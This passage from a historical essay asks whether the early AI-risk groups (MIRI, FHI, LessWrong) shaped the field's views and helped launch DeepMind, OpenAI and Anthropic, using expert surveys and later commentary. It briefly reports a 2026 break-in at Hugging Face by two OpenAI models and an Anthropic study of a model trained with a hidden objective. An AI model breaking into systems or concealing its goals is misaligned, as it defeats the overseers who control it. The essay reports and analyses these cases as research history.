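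In 2016 Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle what experts thought by polling the 193 fellows of AAAI, senior researchers whom the society has honoured. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when people would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded in MIT Technology Review that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat.

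The poll doesn't support that conclusion, because Etzioni never asked about a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe made this point in a reply, adding that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being imminent. The "more than 25 years" category was also so wide that a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in the year 3000. Most of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey would probably have chosen it too, since their median date for high-level machine intelligence alone was 2050. The quarter of fellows who answered "never" are the clearest sign in Etzioni's results that some sceptics had not changed their minds.

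### What the surveys measured

Before 2015, nobody had asked a broad sample of researchers whether the field should do more about safety. In a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 47% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. In a 2019 survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), 68% did.

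| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Want AI safety prioritised more | Even chance that machines outdo people at every task | Chance of human extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 47% | 2061 | – |
| 2019 | 524 (17%) | 68% | – | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | – | 2047 | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | – | 2042 | median 10%, mean 18.3% |

(A dash means that the figure is missing here or that the survey did not ask a comparable question.)

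Some of the rise from 47% to 68% may come from how the surveys defined AI safety. The 2016 survey defined it as research aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities, and gave long-term existential risk as an example. Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. More people can agree with that, including people who would never work on superintelligence. Zhang and colleagues' respondents also rated the importance of 13 problems for the next ten years, and the top five included bias in criminal justice, safe driverless cars and mass surveillance. They rated the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values as less important than the American public did.

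The samples are more alike, since some of the people contacted in 2019 had also taken part in 2016. But both surveys came after the change they might be used to explain. In 2016, still fewer than half of the respondents (47%) asked for more safety research, and we can't infer from that figure how many would have done so in 2012.

AI Impacts ran the newest large survey, collecting answers in December 2024 and publishing them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5% to 10% in a year. That exaggerates the shift, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few more respondents choosing 10% instead of 5% can double the median. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of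 at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024, 51% did, with three versions of the question combined.

These figures also aren't directly comparable with the 8% that the most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe in 2012–2013. The newer question doesn't assume, as Müller and Bostrom's did, that high-level machine intelligence will arrive, and it counts a lasting loss of power as well as extinction. The results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on almost the same question among people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

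An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews suggests how far opinion has moved on the intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel had doubted. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. About a quarter believed that such self-improvement already existed. By then researchers could use the systems they were judging, so the poll is poor evidence about what persuaded anyone in 2014.

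### Separating progress from argument

Better image recognition was a reason to think powerful machines might arrive sooner, but it could not show that they would resist their operators. An argument for that had been available since 2008. Progress therefore seems more likely to have changed researchers' opinions about timing, and argument to have changed their opinions about the danger itself. Selman's slides fit this division. He attributed the new sense of acceleration to machine perception, but when he turned to safeguards he used the phrase "Friendly AI by design". He credited the phrase to Russell, although "Friendly AI" was the Singularity Institute's term.

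The two causes also multiply each other's effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers take long-term risk seriously only if they expect very capable machines within their lifetime and also know a convincing argument that such machines could be dangerous. If 10% of researchers meet each condition independently, 1% meet both. Raising either share to 40% brings the total to 4%, and raising both brings it to 16%. Of that 15-point increase, progress alone would have produced 3 points and argument alone another 3. The other 9 points require both, so it makes no sense to credit them to either cause alone.

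The scientific committee of the Puerto Rico conference is a reason to give argument a substantial share of the credit. Six of its 11 members (Horvitz, Selman, Legg, Norvig, Russell and Murray Shanahan) had written about superhuman machines or an intelligence explosion before the ImageNet result of 2012. Deep learning did not introduce them to the subject, though it may have given them an audience and perhaps made them readier to speak up. But only Legg had close ties to the circle around the early risk groups, and Russell might well have raised the alarm without those groups, as Wiener had in 1960.

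The later surveys suggest that researchers can become more concerned without expecting advanced AI sooner. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2059, yet support for safety research rose well before 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, that date became 12 years earlier, while the median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5%. If shorter forecasts were the main cause of concern, concern should have followed them more closely. The change of definition in 2019 weakens the first comparison, and rounding weakens the second.

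Better evidence would come from surveying the same researchers over time, asking separately how soon they expected advanced AI and how dangerous they thought it would be. If progress in AI changed their minds, those who brought their forecasts forward most after 2012 should also have become the most worried, whether or not they had read Bostrom. Readers of *Superintelligence* should have become more worried than non-readers with the same forecasts if the arguments persuaded them. It would also help to know when views shifted, because the book and the conference could have done little to cause a change between the ImageNet result in autumn 2012 and the first articles of spring 2014, but Selman compared only 2009 with 2015.

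Kruel's interviews are the closest thing to a baseline for such a study, because a few dozen researchers put dates and probabilities on record in 2011 and 2012, before either cause had taken effect. It would be cheap to interview them again and ask when and why they changed their minds. Memory is unreliable, as Horvitz's later description of the AAAI panel suggests, so emails, lecture notes and grant applications from 2012 to 2014 would be better evidence than recollections.

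## What the early effort led to

Influencing a field is worthwhile only if the influence lasts and does good. The formula S × T × D ÷ R accounts for influence that fades, but not for influence that does harm. The early risk groups had little control over what people did with their ideas. Some of the people they reached went on to study AI safety, some started companies to build AI, and a few did both.

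### People, culture and a platform

Flint (2018) made the most direct attempt to trace what the early money achieved, in *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*. He worked from published timelines and his own understanding of how the organisations had developed. He called the result a first pass and did not try to judge whether the effects he found were good.

Flint thought the Singularity Institute might deserve part of the credit for the existence of an AI safety community. Yudkowsky's early writing seemed to have persuaded some key people to take the subject seriously, and LessWrong had produced a worldwide network with a distinctive culture. A substantial number of people had made AI safety their career. Flint knew of two people who had come to work on AI safety full-time through the Institute's summer fellowships, and guessed there were at least two more.

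The Institute's early papers had much less lasting influence. Flint found that the technical research of 2018 did not build directly on their ideas, except in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

Flint traced most of FHI's effect to *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had spent 14 years building an academic reputation, with more than a hundred papers and hundreds of talks, and Flint doubted that the book could have reached so many people without it. A donor who judged FHI in its first years by its planned research would have missed the most important thing it was producing. Toby Ord was working at FHI when he and others launched Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity and which helped to start effective altruism. But Flint found no other FHI staff among the early pledgers, so FHI may not have contributed much to Giving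 What We Can.

These findings fit Ord's guess that growth would matter more than early research. But Flint did his review after the field had grown, and he covered only organisations that had survived.

### The fate of the technical agenda

MIRI's research before 2015 was about idealised reasoners, with little emphasis on deep learning. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, said its guiding question was what people still could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler.

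One example of the work from this period is a result about two programs that can read each other's code and must each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Suppose each program follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise refuse". They seem to be stuck, because each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

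A theorem by the logician Martin Löb solves this problem. It holds that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The programs can prove this by reading the code, so by Löb's theorem they can prove S, and they both cooperate.

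This is a discovery about how reasoners could trust each other without past dealings, but it only works for programs whose behaviour can be proved from their code. A large neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can prove from them how it will treat another network. Löb's theorem was therefore of little use to a researcher in 2018 who wanted to stop a language model from misleading people.

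MIRI did not promise quick applications. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, recalls that Yudkowsky warned readers in 2018 not to look for direct links between MIRI's research and its uses. Ngo now works on such questions and hopes that a better theory of intelligence will help people control neural networks. If he is right, the early papers may still matter, but they would have to do so soon to help with the systems companies are now building.

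MIRI lost hope first. According to TIME (2023), Yudkowsky announced on 1 April 2022 that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. TIME reported that he was not joking. He had decided that nobody would learn to build advanced AI safely in time, and he began urging people on podcasts not to build it at all. MIRI had once planned to create Friendly AI, but it ended up campaigning against building advanced AI.

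The approach that displaced MIRI's also came from someone in its circle. Paul Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing significant research on AI safety by 2013. He came to think researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AI, meaning very capable systems built by extending existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He also expected much more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did. Ngo thinks events have shown that Christiano was right on both points. The early effort therefore helped produce a researcher whose guesses about the technology were better than those in its own papers, which supports Flint's view that its people mattered more than its research.

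### How DeepMind found its first investors

Flint wrote that he had no sense of what the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, had achieved. He may have overlooked the early effort's largest effect. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for money to start DeepMind, where they intended to build general AI. Legg had warned about superintelligent machines in his thesis and was an early commenter on LessWrong. According to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company, Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel at an event that Thiel and the Institute co-hosted.

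Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel, writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement of DeepMind "meant a lot". Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, and DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended. Luke Nosek, Thiel's colleague at the investment firm Founders Fund, did more than Thiel to bring about the firm's first investment in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, helped to fund MIRI, as Thiel did, so both men were paying for efforts to build general AI and for research on its dangers.

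In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) quotes him as saying that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The tweet was partly a taunt, because Yudkowsky had been attacking people like Altman for endangering humanity. But Mallaby's account supports its claim about DeepMind.

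The introduction mattered only if DeepMind would otherwise have struggled to find money. The LessWrong post *Book review*, which discusses Mallaby's book, mentions that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because doing so was clearly contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind then found it increasingly hard to raise enough money, which led to its sale to Google in 2014.

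This suggests that the help came when it was unusually valuable. Two years before the ImageNet result, few investors would have backed a company trying to build general AI, and an endorsement from someone Thiel trusted could have decided whether he invested. A few years later, large technology companies were competing to hire people who understood deep learning. Without Yudkowsky's help, Hassabis and Legg might have started later or gone to work for one of those companies, but it is hard to believe that they would have given up.

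### From DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic

Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed some of the people who had begun to worry about AI. OpenAI's founders presented the company as an alternative to DeepMind because they feared that a single company would monopolise the technology, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave a more personal explanation when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. He said that he had argued about the risks in 2015 with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and that this was the reason OpenAI exists (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026).

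Musk stood to benefit from that story, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying a charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer told the same jury that Musk had simply lost a power struggle.

Altman's original email to Musk about starting the company is better evidence, because he wrote it long before any lawsuit. He had wondered whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and decided that it almost certainly could not. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

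This reasoning turns the early risk groups' warning into a reason to build. Someone who thinks powerful AI is dangerous but unavoidable will want careful people to build it first, and most people consider themselves careful. But OpenAI's founders were also afraid of Google's power, and they could have had that fear without reading Bostrom. The early groups deserve credit or blame for OpenAI only to the extent that fear of the technology itself drove the decision to found it.

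People from the same circle then helped OpenAI directly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, eight times what it gave MIRI that year, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Christiano went to work there, and Dario Amodei, who had become interested in AI risk, ran its safety team.

Ngo argues that safety researchers such as these did a great deal to make AI more powerful. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and others developed as a step towards supervising advanced systems. People compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which they will prefer. Further training then pushes the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. The method made language models more obedient and far more useful. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3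 more than 100 times as large.

ChatGPT used the same method. It also drew on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some safety researchers had worked on WebGPT because they thought a model that could look things up might be more honest. Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the events that most accelerated AI in the field's history, because it brought in many billions of dollars.

Amodei also pushed OpenAI to train much larger models. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that researchers needed a model capable of a meaningful conversation about human values. The result was GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 specialised processors. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and persuaded his colleagues there to take language models seriously. In 2021 Amodei and others founded Anthropic, which soon had a leading model.

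Christiano has defended his part in this. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate examples of good conversations. He also argues that holding AI back can make it more dangerous, because if people leave easy improvements unmade while money and computing power accumulate, someone will later make them all at once, and society will have less time to adjust.

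Ngo replies that safety researchers used this second argument to justify speeding up whatever they were working on. Each assumed that something else would limit progress later, but between them they worked on nearly everything that might have limited it. He is persuasive that the argument was popular, although Christiano could still be right about a particular improvement. Ngo relies heavily on his own recollections and often writes only that something is his "understanding". He also says he isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. He concludes more firmly that people who set out to put safety ahead of capability mostly did the reverse, and that nobody should trust them with great power until they can explain why.

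It is less clear how much of this goes back to the years before 2015. Christiano and Legg were part of the early discussions, but Amodei was still new to the field in 2016, and Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models.

### Matthews's retraction

In the summer of 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism and was surprised to find most people there talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

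He describes two errors. First, he had thought that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Their silence reassured him, as AI experts' silence had reassured Karnofsky in 2012. Second, he had distrusted any argument that needed a series of imaginative leaps. He could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people seemed different.

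Matthews names three people he met at the conference who have since done important work. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do, and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, later founded Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

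These careers are weaker evidence of the early groups' influence than they first appear. Matthews does not say what led any of the three to the subject. Olah was already working on AI at Google, and Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved into AI safety full-time. Matthews also works for Coefficient Giving, which funds this field, though he had little need to bring up his public mistake again.

The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, accepts that Matthews had been wrong but replies that being right can do more harm. He points out that people who feared AI helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and discovered scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model will improve with more computing power and data. These laws gave companies a good idea of what they would get by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one model, which had previously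 been a blind risk.

Henryaj thinks the people who saw AI coming did worse than Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first kept his findings secret and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he feared that Germany was making one. Henryaj suggests that the people who saw AI coming should have begun with secrecy too.

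It is hard to see how the early risk groups could have relied on secrecy as Szilard did. He had a specific physical process to hide, the nuclear chain reaction, and needed to persuade only a few physicists to keep quiet about it. The risk groups wanted to convince a whole field that machines might surpass humanity, and they could not explain the danger without also explaining how powerful the machines would be. That gave people who were more interested in the power than the danger a reason to start building such machines.

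Matthews mainly claims that the early groups foresaw how important AI would become. Henryaj claims that they changed what happened for the worse. Matthews could be right even if Henryaj is wrong, because the groups could have foreseen AI's importance without affecting what happened.

### Whether they foresaw it

The early groups were right that AI might become enormously important within decades, at a time when most researchers thought the question was not worth discussing. They were also right about some details. For example, the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models resembles what Omohundro predicted.

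They were less successful at predicting how AI would develop. MIRI did not expect advanced AI to come from ever larger neural networks, and Yudkowsky expected a much faster jump to superintelligence than has occurred so far. The forecasts that impress Matthews most are recent. He cites two people who predicted in late 2024 how AI would develop in 2025, and a 2024 report in which Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Actual investment was heading for $650–700 billion. These forecasts show that the community now contains skilled forecasters, but they were made when everyone could already use the technology.

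Crediting the early groups with real foresight requires comparing them with similar people who made equally bold predictions. Matthews himself compares them with the Extropians, technology enthusiasts of the 1990s who reasoned about the future in a similar way, and cites a study in which the Extropians' predictions turned out badly. LessWrong drew many of its first members from those circles. So the same style of thinking produced one great success and many failures, and a sceptic in 2010 had no easy way to tell whether the early groups' predictions would succeed or fail.

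### Whether they changed what happened

Judging this claim requires a comparison with a world where the early groups had never existed. Readers debated that comparison in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The AI people have been right a lot*. One argued that things would have gone much the same way, because films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had already made everyone familiar with dangerous machines, and recent progress alone might have led governments, the UN and the Pope to speak out. The same reader argued that companies would have paid for interpretability research because customers don't want a product that nobody understands.

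Another reader answered by listing things that people from effective altruism had built or staffed, including government institutes for AI safety, organisations that test models independently, and training programmes for new researchers. Many of these people had accepted lower salaries or less prestige to do the work. This reader thought it was better to do the work earlier, even if somebody else would have done it eventually.

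The films are a poor substitute for the early groups. Decades of them had not produced a research field, and Michael Littman found that Skynet ended serious discussion of his robots. The argument about commercial incentives is better, but it applies to some safety work more than others. A company has good reason to stop its product from insulting customers, but less reason to study whether a future system might deceive its makers, because the benefits of that work come late, if at all, and also go to its competitors.

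The same unevenness makes it risky to excuse the early groups by arguing that somebody would have built DeepMind and OpenAI anyway. That is quite likely, since large technology companies were already investing heavily by 2015. But anyone who dismisses the harm for this reason must apply the same test to the benefits. If deep learning was bound to attract ambitious companies, it was also likely to worry some scientists, perhaps including Stuart Russell. The early groups deserve more credit for safety research than blame for the companies only if, without them, the companies would have appeared almost as soon but the research would not have.

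There is some reason to believe this. Building powerful AI could make its owners very rich, whereas hardly anyone would pay for research on superintelligence until a few committed donors did. DeepMind does not fit as well, because Hassabis and Legg had little commercial funding available to them in 2010 either.

The introduction to Thiel is also weak evidence for the value of giving the Singularity Institute more money, even if the Institute had a huge effect on history through it. The introduction depended on Yudkowsky's acquaintance with one investor and cost almost nothing. Another $100,000 for the Institute in 2010 would not have produced another investor like Thiel or another company like DeepMind.

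### Whether the change was for the better

Defenders of the early effort can point out that all three leading companies had people who took the danger seriously from the start. Legg founded DeepMind's technical team for AGI safety. Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but held off releasing it, which Ngo counts in its favour. If the same technology had come from companies whose leaders had never thought about loss of control, there might have been nobody inside to object.

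But the same people often worked on both safety and building more capable AI. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, Legg had recently founded a second, secretive team to build AGI, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team". In 2021 many of OpenAI's leading safety researchers left, several of them to start a competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic later held Claude back, but this did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT.

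Safety research has made some progress. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The successful teams used interpretability tools, among other methods, so Olah's line of research has led to something practical. One sceptical Forum reader compared the result to killing cancer cells in a dish, since the researchers had planted the problem and the teams knew there was something to find.

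Another possible benefit is more money for causes other than AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders, several of whom came from this milieu, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A reader cited an estimate that this could come to about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has disbursed in its history. Much of it may go to global health, the cause that Matthews feared AI would crowd out. However, the sum depends on Anthropic's valuation, which the company earns by selling the technology whose long-term risks prompted the early effort.

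Whether all this outweighs the harm depends largely on how much time the field lost because of the early groups. The field's whole 2014 budget would cover only about eight hours of its expected spending in 2026, so even a short delay today allows more work than the early groups ever paid for directly. Their main contribution must therefore be the growth they caused.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety spending stays level for the five years before very capable machines arrive, and that a tenth of it exists only because of the early groups. Without them, the field would have done 10% less work each year, but it would have caught up if the machines had arrived about seven months later. So if the early groups brought the machines' arrival forward by more than about seven months, they left the world less prepared than it would have been without them. If they were responsible for half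 of the spending, that threshold would be five years.

Nobody has a good estimate of either number. The calculation also leaves out how well people spent the money and whether competition between the companies made them careless. Yudkowsky has written that the launch of OpenAI, the part he regrets most, "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Christiano, who learned about the problem in the same community, thinks some of the acceleration may have made the transition safer.
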